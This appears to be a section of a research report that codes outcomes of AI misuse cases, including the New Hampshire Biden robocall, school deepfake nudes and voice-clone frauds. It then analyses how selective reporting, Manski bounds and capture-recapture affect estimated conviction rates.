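| Biden robocall, New Hampshire, January 2024 | 9,581 calls telling voters to skip a primary | Phone companies' records | 22 counts, acquitted of all | $6 million fine and $22,500 civil judgment | 8 months to the fine, 17 to the acquittal, 22 to the judgment |
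| Almendralejo, Spain, by July 2023 | Fake nudes of about 20 girls | Parents' reports about images shared among teenagers | 15 boys convicted, a year's probation each | €2,000 data protection fine | About 11 months to the conviction, 28 to news of the fine |
| Westfield, New Jersey, summer or autumn 2023 | Fake nudes of several schoolgirls | Students and the school | No charge as of January 2024 | School suspension, according to a victim's family | Under 8 months to the police decision |
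| David Anthony Sanchez, Florida, no start date found | $260,000 fraud with a cloned voice | No public account found | Guilty plea, 47 months in prison | None found | Cannot be calculated |
| Hong Kong voice clone, January 2020 | $35 million fraud | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Arup video call, Hong Kong, early 2024 | Fraud of about $25 million | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
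| Malware made with generative AI, Japan, start unknown | Malicious software, no known victim | Unknown | Convicted in October 2024, suspended sentence | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fake video shown to police, Florida, March 2026 | False crime report | Unknown | Arrested, charge unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

"None found" and "no public account found" mean that a search came up empty. "Unknown" makes no such promise.

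### A fine and an acquittal for the same robocall

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got a call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice, urging them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admits he arranged the calls. A regulator, a jury and a civil court have since reached different results on what he did.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, fined Kramer $6 million. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) is mainly about the caller ID. The calls displayed a phone number from the household of a former state Democratic Party chair, who was organising a write-in campaign for Biden and had nothing to do with the calls. US law forbids sending false caller ID with intent to defraud or cause harm, whatever the call is about. The cloned voice was further evidence of Kramer's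 intent, but the FCC could have fined him even if he had used a human impersonator.

Kramer faced 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, and a jury acquitted him of all 22 on 13 June 2025, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). County attorneys across the state had brought the charges separately before they were combined into one trial. A researcher who counted each county's case would record several acquittals for one episode.

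Kramer made two main arguments, according to an Associated Press report in Insurance Journal (2025). He said the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll, as the national party had not approved its date. He also said he wanted to warn people about AI and called the robocall his "one good deed this year". The verdict does not show which argument persuaded the jury, if either did. Kramer never denied being behind the calls, so the verdict does not mean that police caught the wrong man.

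The League of Women Voters and three voters brought a civil case against Kramer, who neither answered the complaint nor attended the hearing. In October 2025 a magistrate judge therefore recommended a default judgment against him (US District Court for the District of New Hampshire, *Report and Recommendation*, 2025). Each voter was entitled to $500 under a federal law on automated calls and a total of $2,000 under two state election laws. The magistrate tripled this to $7,500 each, or $22,500 altogether, because Kramer had acted knowingly. All three voters had realised that the call was fake and had voted anyway, but the court still treated them as victims of an attempt to stop them voting. The Laconia Daily Sun reported that the district judge accepted these recommendations.

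The acquittal and the civil judgment can both stand because, as the magistrate explained in a footnote, the civil claims rested on different laws and needed less proof than the criminal charges.

The fine and the civil judgment are not independent findings against Kramer. He gave the FCC no substantive response either, so neither body heard a defence, and the magistrate relied on the FCC's findings when deciding that he had acted knowingly. The dispute is over whether his conduct was a crime. The facts are convincing because of his own account. In a February 2024 interview with the FCC and the state attorney general's office, he said that he had written the script and deliberately chosen the phone number.

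The coding sheet lists the episode as "yes" for identified, named, charged and sanctioned, "no" for convicted, and "acquittal" under other endings. The episode should stay in the data, with intent marked as disputed, even though misuse requires an intent to cause harm and a jury cleared him. The jury decided whether prosecutors had proved particular offences, while the FCC found that he did intend to harm voters. Removing every acquittal would also make the conviction rate among decided cases 100 per cent by definition.

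Kramer is marked "yes" for sanctioned, but he has refused to pay either the fine or the judgment, so a study that counted only paid penalties would record no sanction for him. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that carried the calls, agreed to pay a $1 million penalty, which should not go in the perpetrator's row.

The recorded outcome in this case also depends on the length of the follow-up. A coder would have entered the fine and an open criminal case after 12 months, and would have added the acquittal and the civil judgment after 24 months.

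### Two school cases with different endings

In 2023, parents in the Spanish town of Almendralejo reported that fake nude pictures of their daughters were circulating in WhatsApp groups. One mother said this had been going on since July. Scottish Legal News' *Spain* reports that a youth court in Badajoz sentenced 15 schoolboys to a year's probation for creating and spreading the pictures. Fudzilla reports that the court convicted them of 20 counts of creating child abuse images and 20 counts of offences against the girls' moral integrity, and ordered them to attend classes on gender equality and the responsible use of technology.

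This case could therefore be recorded in a dataset as one episode, 15 offenders, about 20 victims or 40 counts. In a small collection, the choice has a large effect on the totals. Almendralejo is one of three cases in the table with a conviction, but it accounts for 15 of the 17 people convicted. Younger boys may also have taken part without being convicted, because Spanish law does not hold children under 14 criminally responsible. A coder who found any would add "suspect too young to prosecute" as another ending for the case.

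The boys' names are not public, so the entries are "yes" for identified and "no" for named. The judgment was by agreement, meaning the defence accepted it without a full trial, and it counts as a conviction, as a guilty plea would. It is dated Thursday 20 June 2024, but Fudzilla put the conviction on a Tuesday, probably the day the news came out. A difference of a few weeks hardly matters over 11 months, but it could put a conviction on the wrong side of a fixed cut-off date.

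In November 2025, Ara's *Groundbreaking sanction* (2025) reported that Spain's data protection agency had fined a distributor of the images €2,000. This was more than 16 months after the judgment, and a coder who closed the file at the conviction, or followed the case for only 24 months from July 2023, would have missed it. The coder should enter "yes" for sanctioned, but should check the agency's decision before assuming that the person fined was one of the 15 boys.

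In a similar case the same year, a student at Westfield High School in New Jersey allegedly used AI to make nude images of girls at the school and shared them. By the end of January 2024, local police had formally declined to bring criminal charges, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

The public explanation for that decision is weak. A victim's mother told Forbes she understood from the police that the suspects' statements would be unusable in court because the school had interviewed them with officers present but without their parents. Forbes cited a 2000 New Jersey Supreme Court ruling that excludes what a child under 14 says to police in custody unless a parent is present or truly unavailable. But the boy accused in a later lawsuit was 15, so the rule would not have automatically excluded his statement. It may have applied to another suspect, since the mother spoke of several.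 Even then, police could have relied on other evidence, such as the images or what other students had seen. A coder should enter "no" for charged, dated January 2024, and record the reason as the mother's account rather than the police's.

TAPinto's *Lawsuit Criticizes Lack of Charges in Westfield Fake Nude Pix Case* (2024) covers the lawsuit, in which a victim argues that public institutions, including the police, failed to protect the girls. WPG Talk Radio reported that her family was seeking $150,000 for each fake image. "Sanctioned" should stay "unknown" until the case ends, as in Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139.

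Accounts differ on whether the school punished anyone. News 12 New Jersey, citing a victim and her mother, reported that the school suspended the student and later let him return. According to the report in the AI Incident Database, nobody took meaningful disciplinary action. Both can be true if the suspension was short. A suspension could count as a sanction, but grouping it with a $6 million fine would make the category almost meaningless, so a study should report school discipline separately.

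This case may have a third branch, a lawsuit against an app developer. An article in the AI Incident Database mentions a federal lawsuit alleging that the Westfield images came from an app called ClothOff. The Post Millennial describes a New Jersey teenager's suit against ClothOff's developer over fake nudes that a male classmate had made from photos she posted at 14. The state, the app and the kind of offender all match, but they could also match in a case from another school. A coder should check whether the complaint names the school before linking the two. Even if the link is right, a judgment against the developer would not be an outcome for the male student.

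In both school cases, the victims were teenage girls, the suspects were boys they could have known, and adults learned of the images soon enough to go to the police. The Spanish case ended in 15 convictions within a year, while the New Jersey case ended in no charges. Spanish prosecutors could use existing offences that do not mention AI, and New Jersey police may have had worse evidence, a less suitable law or less interest in prosecuting a teenager. Two cases are too few to show which of these mattered most.

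### A prison sentence with no starting date

The US Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026) describes how David Anthony Sanchez pretended to be N3ON, a popular online streamer, to get money from the organisers of a memecoin (a cryptocurrency based on an internet joke or celebrity). Sanchez set up online accounts that seemed to belong to the streamer and posed as both N3ON and N3ON's representative. He signed agreements in N3ON's name and sent an AI-generated voice recording to confirm the deal. The victims transferred about $260,000 in cryptocurrency to accounts he controlled.

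Sanchez pleaded guilty to money laundering and aggravated identity theft. Neither offence mentions AI or is called fraud, so even a search for wire fraud convictions would miss this case. It is easy to find because prosecutors mentioned the cloned voice in the headline of their press release. They might not have mentioned AI there if Sanchez had used it only to write emails.

It is hard to say how much the AI contributed, because the voice recording was one of several deceptions, along with the accounts and the signed agreements. The AI Incident Database's test, whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without AI, might exclude the case if the organisers already believed him when they heard the recording. The case clearly counts as misuse under the definition used here, because he deliberately used an AI voice to deceive the organisers.

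Sanchez's case has one of the clearest outcomes of the eight but one of the least complete timelines. The release does not give the date of the fraud, the date of the charge or how investigators found him, and web and news searches did not turn up these details. The time from offence to sentence therefore can't be calculated. Anyone studying how long AI fraud cases take would have to leave him out or look up the charge on the federal docket.

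Coders can also get the sentencing date wrong. The Justice Department's release, dated 24 November 2026, refers to "today's sentence". Newsroom America's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months for AI Voice Impersonation* (2026) repeats that quotation but was published on 30 November, so a coder who had only the article could easily enter a date six days late. The article adds that the judge also ordered Sanchez to repay the victims. Restitution is part of the criminal sentence here, so it does not belong under "sanctioned".

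### Cases with less information

The Hong Kong voice-clone fraud happened in January 2020, almost seven years ago, so lack of time is unlikely to explain the missing outcome. In the last step described in the AI Incident Database summary, US authorities were reportedly asked to help trace money sent to American banks. The victim worked in Hong Kong for a Japanese company, and the investigators were in the United Arab Emirates. An arrest could have been reported in any of these places, and in any of several languages.

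The entry also gives a researcher little to search for, because it does not name the manager, the company or anyone allegedly involved, and the only organisation it names is Centennial Bank. The estimate of at least 17 participants does not show that investigators knew who they were, so "identified" should be recorded as "unknown".

If a court has convicted any of the 17, that person's role matters, because some participants in this kind of fraud may only have lent their bank accounts, while others planned the call or cloned the voice. Under the rule that one convicted perpetrator is enough, a $35 million fraud could count as solved when only an account holder has been convicted. The coding sheet should record each convicted person's role so that readers can see whether any organisers were convicted.

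The Arup case is similar, but news reports of it are easier to find because the victim is well known. In early 2024 a Hong Kong employee of the engineering company transferred about $25 million after a video call in which fraudsters used deepfakes of colleagues. Again, the victim's name doesn't help with finding a defendant on a court docket.

The Japanese malware case is unusual because it led to a conviction without a known victim. In October 2024 a Tokyo court gave a man a suspended prison sentence for creating malware with generative AI. Making malware without a legitimate reason can be a crime in Japan even if nobody uses it. The case still counts as misuse if the maker intended to cause harm.

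The most recent case began on 24 March 2026 in Lake Mary, Florida. According to the Seminole County Chamber's *Lake Worth Man Arrested After Using AI-Generated Deepfake Video*, a man approached a sheriff's deputy in a shop and said people had got into the deputy's patrol car. He showed the deputy a three-second video on his phone as evidence. Investigators believe he made the video with AI. He was later arrested in Puerto Rico.

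The arrest does not show whether prosecutors charged him, and at this stage he is only believed to have used AI. If an examination of the file showed that he had edited it by hand, the case would have to be removed from the data, whatever the court decided about the false report. A court could also convict him without establishing whether he used AI, because lying to the police is an offence either way. A coder should therefore record how certain the use of AI is, separately from the outcome.

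### What led investigators to a suspect

The Biden robocall has the most detailed public account of tracing, and it shows that a call can be traced even when its caller ID is false. A call may pass through several companies before it reaches a phone, and each company knows who passed it the call. The FCC worked with the phone industry's traceback group, which follows calls backwards through this chain, and they found that Lingo had put a number of the calls onto the network. Lingo said it had received the calls from Life Corp., and Life identified Voice Broadcasting, a calling service under the same ownership, whose client was Kramer.

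This took little time. The former party chair complained to the state attorney general's office at 9:11 on the morning after the calls. Life's response to the FCC's subpoena is dated 7 February 2024, 17 days after the calls, and the order cites it as evidence that Kramer was the client. Later that month a street magician told NBC News that Kramer had hired him to make the recording. The coding sheet should therefore have separate dates for "identified" and "named", even though they were only a couple of weeks apart in this case.

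Investigators could trace the calls to Kramer because every company involved was willing or legally obliged to answer, and because he had hired a commercial calling service without hiding who he was. His emails show that he sent the magician a script at 8:57 a.m. on 20 January, received two versions of the fake voice by 10:13, and told Voice Broadcasting the next day which number to display. A fraudster who paid a foreign calling service under a false name could have stopped the same investigation at its last step.

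An AI company's records would have led to Kramer less directly. The magician made the recording with ElevenLabs software, so the account data would have identified him, and investigators would have needed him to name Kramer. Banning the account would have cut off the magician but not Kramer. Such records are more useful when the people directing an operation write the prompts themselves, as they did in some of Anthropic's cases, where they also mentioned their employers.

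Payment records are similar. Kramer's father sent the magician $150 through Venmo, a payment app, so the record alone would have pointed to the father. It was still useful as confirmation because it matched the emails and what Kramer told investigators. In the Hong Kong fraud, the US was reportedly asked to help trace the money, but tracing it leads first to the holder of the receiving account, who may be an organiser, someone paid to lend an account, or another victim whose identity was stolen.

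Prosecutors did not say in their release how the FBI found Sanchez. The agency may have followed the payments, since he controlled the accounts that received the cryptocurrency and turned much of it into dollars, and a business that makes such exchanges may have identity documents for its customers. But a victim or the real N3ON could just as well have given the FBI a lead. A coder should enter "unknown" rather than the most plausible method.

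In the two school cases, as in many of the South Korean ones, suspects seem to have been identified mainly because they knew the victim. Questioning people around the victim takes less work than a traceback and requires no help from foreign companies. It produces suspects quickly, but a court may not accept the resulting evidence, as the dispute over the Westfield interviews shows.

Phones and computers probably matter more after police have identified a suspect. Police usually need a suspect before they know whose phone to seize, although a device taken in one investigation can reveal a different crime. None of the public accounts described here shows that a seized device first led police to the suspect. In a deepfake case, the original photos and the app on a phone could determine whether prosecutors can prove who made the images.

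For this reason, the coding sheet should have one field for the first lead to the suspect and another for the evidence that supported the charge. For Kramer, the first field would list phone company records and the second, at least in the FCC's case, would list his emails and interview. If both went into a single field, readers might think investigators solved the case through the $150 payment.

### When the trail ends

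Many cases stop appearing in public sources before they have a legal outcome. If somebody has searched for an outcome and found none, the entry should read "no public outcome found" and list the sources, search terms and languages used, the date of the last search, and the last stage that a source confirms. Readers need these details to judge how thorough the search was. If nobody has searched, the entry should read "unknown, not searched".

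These are the open questions in the cases above:

| Open question | Search so far | Entry | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has anyone collected Kramer's fine or civil judgment? | One news search | No public outcome found; he was refusing to pay in December 2025 | The federal civil docket and the FCC |
| When did Sanchez commit the fraud, when was he charged, and how did the FBI find him? | Prosecutors' release, a news article, web and news searches | No public answer found | The federal criminal docket |
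| Did a court convict anyone for the 2020 Hong Kong fraud? | None for later developments | Unknown, not searched | Courts and news in Hong Kong, the Emirates and the US |
| Did a court convict anyone for the Arup fraud? | None for later developments | Unknown, not searched | Hong Kong police and courts |
| Did prosecutors charge the man in the Lake Mary case? | None for later developments | Unknown, not searched | The court docket in Seminole County |

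One news search is weak evidence about Kramer's debts. Journalists covered his refusal to pay because it was surprising, but they might not report a routine payment or a lien on his property. A docket search would be much better evidence about the civil judgment, but it would not establish whether he has paid the FCC fine, which the government would have to collect separately.

Coding "no public outcome found" as "no" would be especially risky when the accused is a minor, because juvenile courts often keep their cases private. If New Jersey prosecutors had reconsidered the Westfield case after January 2024 and taken it to a juvenile court, the public might never have learned that they had. A "no" dated January 2024 would still be correct for that date, but it would not describe the final outcome.

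Coders should also keep any case number they find. The Almendralejo boys' names are not public, but the number of their judgment, 86/2024, makes it possible to find later commentary on the case. Even public names can mislead. Sanchez used at least two aliases, and an earlier report might have used one of them.

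## How selective reporting biases the rates

Two of the eight cases above were chosen because they ended in convictions. Nobody picks cases for a news-based database that way, but the result can be similar, because a crime that leads to a trial has more chances to become public than one that police never solve. Selection bias occurs when a case's outcome affects its chance of getting into the data, and it can make a conviction rate more than ten times too high. Some gaps in the records make the rate too low, and the net effect varies by type of misuse.

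### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues list six filters that an incident has to pass before it appears in a public database. The list covers AI harms of every kind, and only the attribution filter has to change to fit misuse. Instead of recognising the harm as an AI failure, somebody has to know that the perpetrator used AI.

| Filter | What has to happen | An episode that fails |
|---|---|---|
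| Detection | Harm occurs and someone can notice it | A company never notices that a hacker copied its files |
| Attribution | Someone recognises the role of AI | A fraud victim never learns that the caller's voice was a clone |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | A victim deletes the messages out of shame |
| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches someone who reports it | A bank refunds the customer and keeps the file to itself |
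| Capture | The database picks up the report | A local newspaper covers the case, but nobody submits the article |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | The fraudster used AI only to correct spelling |

An episode must pass all six filters to reach the database, so small advantages at each filter multiply. If episodes that end in a conviction are 1.62 times as likely as others to pass each filter, they are about 18 times (1.62⁶) as likely to reach the database.

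### Why solved cases are easier to find

Kearns, Betus and Lemieux (2018), in *Why Do Some Terrorist Attacks Receive More Media Attention Than Others?*, counted news articles about 136 terrorist attacks in the United States between 2006 and 2015. They found that attacks that led to an arrest had 287 per cent more coverage, or almost four times as much, after allowing for the number of deaths, the type of target and the perpetrator's religion. More than a quarter of the attacks had no coverage in the sources they searched.

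An arrest may have less effect on whether a case becomes public at all than on how much coverage it gets. Articles about the arrest and trial count towards the coverage total, and police may work harder on cases that are already famous. When the researchers also allowed for whether the person or group responsible was known, the figure for arrests fell to between 135 and 162 per cent. But an AI fraud without a suspect can usually make the news only when it comes to light, while a solved one can also make the news at the arrest, the plea and the sentence.

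Police may also learn that AI was used only after they have a suspect, from a seized phone or a chatbot company's records. Without a suspect, the main evidence is often what the victim noticed. According to FBI figures that Mengesha and colleagues cite, Americans filed about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, and about 4,400 of them (6 per cent) mentioned AI. About 85 per cent of the complaints concerned a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. The share of these frauds that involved AI could be almost anywhere between 6 and 85 per cent. If police search the computers of the few fraudsters they catch, they'll find any AI use in the solved cases, but many unsolved cases that involved AI will still be counted as ordinary fraud.

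Unsolved cases sometimes become well known. In the Westfield school case, police had recovered none of the fake nudes, according to the news reports Richards and colleagues analysed. The case still drew national attention because a victim and several parents campaigned for new laws, but few fraud victims want that kind of publicity.

Prosecutors routinely publicise their work. The US Department of Justice has an online archive of 237,372 press releases from federal prosecutors' offices, including 23,621 on financial fraud and 2,298 on cybercrime. These offices have much less reason to publicise cases in which they failed to find a fraudster.

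Even in cases that reach court, prosecutors' failures get less publicity than their successes. Today's General Counsel's *PR Mill Shuts Down When DOJ Loses A Case* (2016) summarises a complaint by two defence lawyers, one of them a former federal prosecutor, that the US Department of Justice announces charges and convictions but "acts like acquittals never occur". NACDL's *Case Tracker*, a project of the US association of criminal defence lawyers, found unusual secrecy in 2025 about cases in which a grand jury, the panel of citizens that approves serious federal charges, had refused to approve them. Defence lawyers have an interest in making prosecutors look bad, but the complaint is plausible. Suppose that courts convict 80 of 100 defendants and acquit 20. A researcher who finds every conviction but only half of the acquittals will calculate a conviction rate of 89 per cent instead of 80.

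Researchers' rules for including incidents can also favour solved cases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* includes an incident only if it became public through credible reporting, such as a lawsuit or a regulator's action, and only if the report has enough detail to code. Both rules are sensible, but cases that went to trial meet them much more easily.

### Why convictions go missing

Threat reports have the opposite effect, because they usually add cases to the databases before anyone is charged. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, warns that the number of accounts a company bans reflects its investment in detection. The same is probably true of the number of cases it publishes in threat reports. If a company hired more investigators and published twice as many cases, the conviction rate in the databases would fall even if police and courts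 worked as before.

Older entries may also lack verdicts, because contributors can easily miss a sentencing that comes two years after the crime. When Mengesha and colleagues studied the AI Incident Database, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, although some use search alerts.

Other convictions get almost no news coverage. Private juvenile proceedings matter most for sexual deepfakes, because many of the suspects are teenagers. Judges can also seal a case, for example to protect an ongoing investigation. Mengesha and colleagues point out that governments suppress reports of some terrorism-related incidents for national security reasons.

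Richards and colleagues found that almost all reports in the AI Incident Database come from English-language media, and Allmendinger and colleagues warn that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. This language bias does not necessarily skew the conviction rate, because it excludes unsolved cases as well as convictions. It does skew the rate if courts in the underrepresented countries convict more or less often than those in English-speaking ones, or if English-language media report a foreign crime but not the verdict.

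### How much the rate can change

Suppose that a court convicts the perpetrator in a share p of all episodes. A convicted case has a probability a of getting into the database, and any other case has a probability b. Convictions then make up this share of the database:

ap / [ap + b(1 − p)]

If 2 per cent of 10,000 episodes of AI misuse end in conviction, there are 200 convicted cases and 9,800 others. A database that includes 90 per cent of the convicted cases and 5 per cent of the others would contain 180 convicted cases and 490 others. The conviction rate in the database would be 180 out of 670, or 26.9 per cent, more than 13 times the true rate.

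These inputs are invented, but the example shows why a confidence interval doesn't protect against selective reporting. The 95 per cent Wilson interval for 180 out of 670 runs from 23.6 to 30.3 per cent, far above 2 per cent. Collecting ten times as many cases in the same way would only narrow the interval around the wrong rate.

It is easier to work backwards with odds, which here means the number of convicted cases divided by the number of other cases:

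odds in the database = (a/b) × true odds

The odds in the database are 180/490, or 0.367. Dividing them by a/b, which is 18, gives true odds of 0.0204. The true share is these odds divided by one plus the odds, or 2 per cent.

The result depends only on the ratio a/b. A database that held 18 per cent of convicted cases and 1 per cent of the others would be much smaller but would also show a rate of 26.9 per cent. The table shows how much the ratio matters.

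| a/b | Rate in the database if the true rate is 2% | True rate if the database shows 26.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 42.4% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 26.9% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 15.5% |
| 5 | 9.3% | 6.8% |
| 18 | 26.9% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 67.1% | 0.4% |

There seems to be no published estimate of a/b for AI misuse, but for investment fraud it could be very high. Mengesha and colleagues cite research, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, which found that only about 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. If 6 per cent of complaints about AI fraud mention AI, about 0.3 per cent of victims make a complaint that mentions it. Journalists can find victims who never complained, so b could be higher than 0.3 per cent, but a ratio of 100 is plausible.

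For deepfakes at schools, the ratio may be close to 1 or lower. Parents often talk to journalists soon after they find out, whereas a juvenile court may decide the case in private months later. Applying one correction to both kinds of misuse would therefore be a mistake.

Comparing conviction rates for different types of misuse is risky without correcting for selective reporting. Suppose that 2 per cent of episodes lead to a conviction for both school deepfakes and fraud, but that episodes ending in conviction are more likely to enter the database than other episodes, twice as likely for school deepfakes and 18 times as likely for fraud. The database will then show conviction rates of 3.9 per cent for school deepfakes and 26.9 per cent for fraud, so fraudsters will seem about seven times as likely to be convicted.

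Changes over time can mislead in the same way. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes two trends in the AI Incident Database. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, but individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that the loss of coverage is probably much the larger effect. If journalists lose interest in unsolved voice-clone frauds but still cover trials, b will fall while a stays the same. In the example above, halving b to 2.5 per cent raises the conviction rate in the database from 26.9 to 42.4 per cent, although the number of convictions has not changed.

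The formula also assumes that the database shows the correct outcome for every case it includes. If the entries for half of the 180 convictions omit the outcome, a researcher who treats those cases as unconvicted will find 90 convictions among 670 cases, or 13.4 per cent. The two errors partly cancel out, but the result is still nearly seven times the true rate.

### Bounds when outcomes are unknown

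Suppose a researcher has 100 cases, with 8 known convictions, 12 cases known to have ended without one, and 80 unknown outcomes. If none of the 80 ended in a conviction, the conviction rate is 8 per cent. If all of them did, it is 88 per cent. Without further assumptions, the rate could be anywhere between these bounds. Using only the 20 known outcomes would give 40 per cent.

The economist Charles Manski is known for this way of handling missing data. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) applied it early in the pandemic, when nobody knew how many untested people had the virus. Because tests missed many infections, the reported share of infected people who became severely ill was too high. A conviction rate calculated from a database that misses many unsolved crimes is likewise too high.

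Manski and Molinari narrowed the range by making assumptions about the infection rate among untested people. A researcher studying misuse could assume that the conviction rate among the 80 unknown cases is no higher than the 40 per cent among the known ones. This assumption seems reasonable when convictions are easier to find than dropped cases, and it lowers the upper bound on the overall conviction rate from 88 to 40 per cent.

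We can also assume a limit on how much the known and unknown cases differ. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) does this for covid by limiting how selective the testing was. Suppose the odds of conviction are between 1 and 10 times as high in the known cases as in the unknown ones. If the odds are the same, the overall conviction rate is 40 per cent, as in the known cases. The known odds are 8 to 12, or 0.67, and a tenth of that corresponds to a conviction rate of 6.25 per cent, or 5 of the 80 unknown cases, which makes the overall rate 13 per cent. The limit of 10 is a guess, and readers can recalculate the range with a different one.

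Researching a random sample of the unknown cases would be better than making more assumptions about them. If a researcher picked 20 of the 80 unknown cases at random, established all 20 outcomes and found one conviction, the best estimate of the conviction rate for the whole set would be 12 per cent, with a range of roughly 9 to 27 per cent. This works only if the researcher can find all 20 outcomes. Checking only the cases with a named suspect would bring back the selection bias.

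Bounds on a rate can be fairly narrow when less information is missing. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, it was debatable whether an AI agent had caused some of the recorded events. The share of agent-caused events that involved real harm was between 27 and 42 per cent, depending on how those records were classified.

None of these ranges account for cases missing from the data. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) proposes applying Manski's bounds to those cases too, giving an interval that widens as the share of unreported incidents grows. If the 100 cases are half of all episodes, the conviction rate could be anywhere from 4 per cent (8 of 200) to 94 per cent (188 of 200). This range is of little practical use, but the data can't narrow it without assumptions about the missing half.

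### Estimating the number of missing cases

Capture-recapture is a method for estimating how many cases are missing from every list. Ecologists use it to count animals by marking the ones they catch, releasing them, and later checking how many in a second catch are marked.

Suppose one database has 200 episodes, another has 150, and 60 are in both. The first database contains 60 of the 150 episodes in the second, or 40 per cent. If it also contains 40 per cent of all episodes, the total would be 500 (200 × 150 / 60). The two databases hold 290 different episodes between them, so 210 would be missing from both.

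*Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* directly calculates the number of cases missing from both lists. It multiplies the number of cases found only on one list by the number found only on the other, then divides by the number on both. Here that gives 140 × 90 / 60, or 210 again.

If the databases contain 20 convictions and the missing episodes contain none, the conviction rate falls from 6.9 per cent (20 of 290) to 4 per cent (20 of 500). *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* lists four conditions for a reliable total, and AI misuse data have trouble with most of them:

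- **Independence.** Being on one list must not change a case's chance of being on the other.
- **Correct matching.** Researchers must recognise when two entries describe the same case. If they miss 10 of the 60 matches, the estimated total rises from 500 to 600.
- **Equal chances.** Every case must have the same chance of getting onto a given list. The Arup fraud is probably in every large database, while a small fraud may have almost no chance of getting into any.
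- **A closed population.** Cases must not enter or leave the group during the study. For misuse, this mostly means that both lists must cover the same period.

The biggest problem is that the formula assumes the two lists are independent. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw on largely the same news sources, so a widely reported case is likely to be in both. Suppose the true total is 1,000 episodes. Two independent lists of 200 and 150 would share about 30 of them. If common news sources double the overlap to 60, the formula gives a total of 500, and the 20 convictions appear to be 4 per cent of episodes instead of 2 per cent. The estimated rate is therefore probably too high, unless the databases have also missed many convictions.

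Health researchers have had similar problems. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* notes that doctors are more likely to report severe cases, which can make the estimated total too small. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of Norway, suggests that when the police and labour inspectors know about a death at work, the doctor completing the death certificate probably does too. It also quotes earlier research saying that the independence of sources cannot be tested directly.

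A third list can help because it lets researchers examine the links between the other two. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, but found only one study that used three.

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between lists to estimate how many cases they all missed, so it doesn't work when one list takes its cases from another. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a collection of aviation accidents, dropped a planned capture-recapture estimate because it had already imported the two lists it wanted to use for comparison. According to the paper, a more complex statistical model would not have solved this. MIT's tracker has the same problem, since it takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database. If both held the same 200 incidents, the formula would give a total of 200, no matter how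 many incidents both had missed.

In the Bohol study, two of the sources of death records were closely linked, so the researchers merged them into one official list and compared it with church records. For AI misuse, researchers could merge all the news-based databases and compare the combined list with one from police or banks. The two lists would still be partly dependent, because journalists get many of their stories from the police.

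Researchers can also show how much an estimate depends on the assumption that the lists are independent. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) recalculated an estimate of casualties under different assumptions about how closely two lists were linked. The total changed little when the assumed link was weak but rose considerably when it was strong. In the example above, the total is 500 if the lists are independent, 750 if shared sources increased the overlap by half, and 1,000 if they doubled it. Publishing all three totals would be more informative than publishing only the first.

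### Remedies and their costs

The best remedy is to choose the cases before anyone knows how they will end. A researcher could take a random sample of 500 complaints soon after victims file them, then look up the outcomes two or three years later. A conviction could not affect whether a case got into the sample. If the true conviction rate were 2 per cent, the researcher would expect about 10 convictions, which would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 3.6 per cent. This method takes years, requires access to confidential complaints, and misses crimes that nobody reported.

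An easier version uses old news reports and follows only episodes that journalists covered before any arrest. This excludes cases that became public because of an arrest, but it also leaves out crimes that police discovered and solved at the same time, so the resulting rate could be too low. Early coverage may still favour cases with an obvious suspect, which would make the rate too high.

Researchers can avoid checking famous cases more often than obscure ones by setting fixed follow-up dates. They might search for every case 12, 24 and 36 months after it began, whether or not it was still in the news. At half an hour per search, 500 cases would take 750 hours. The schedule also wouldn't correct bias in how the cases were chosen. The conviction rate for the 670 cases in the earlier example would still be 26.9 per cent, however carefully someone followed them.

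Victim surveys can count crimes that never reach the police. Mengesha and colleagues use the 4.8 per cent complaint rate to estimate that about 62,000 US complaints of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025 represent 1.24 million victims. If 2 per cent of complaints led to a conviction, and unreported frauds never did, about 0.1 per cent of victims would see someone convicted. But the complaint rate comes from older surveys of a broader group of frauds, and people who lose their savings may be more likely to complain than those who lose $50.

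Surveys also need many participants. If one adult in 1,000 is a victim of AI fraud each year, a survey of 10,000 adults will include about 10 victims. Some won't know that the fraudster used AI, and few will know whether a court convicted anyone. Surveys are therefore better for estimating the number of crimes than for learning their outcomes.

If police and court records identify each case by the same number from the first complaint to the judgment, researchers can find verdicts that no journalist covered, including convictions of juveniles. This requires agencies to share confidential data, and removing names to protect privacy can make the links between records harder to check, as the study of homeless deaths in France found. The records would also need a field for AI use, and researchers would probably lose track of a case that moved to another country.

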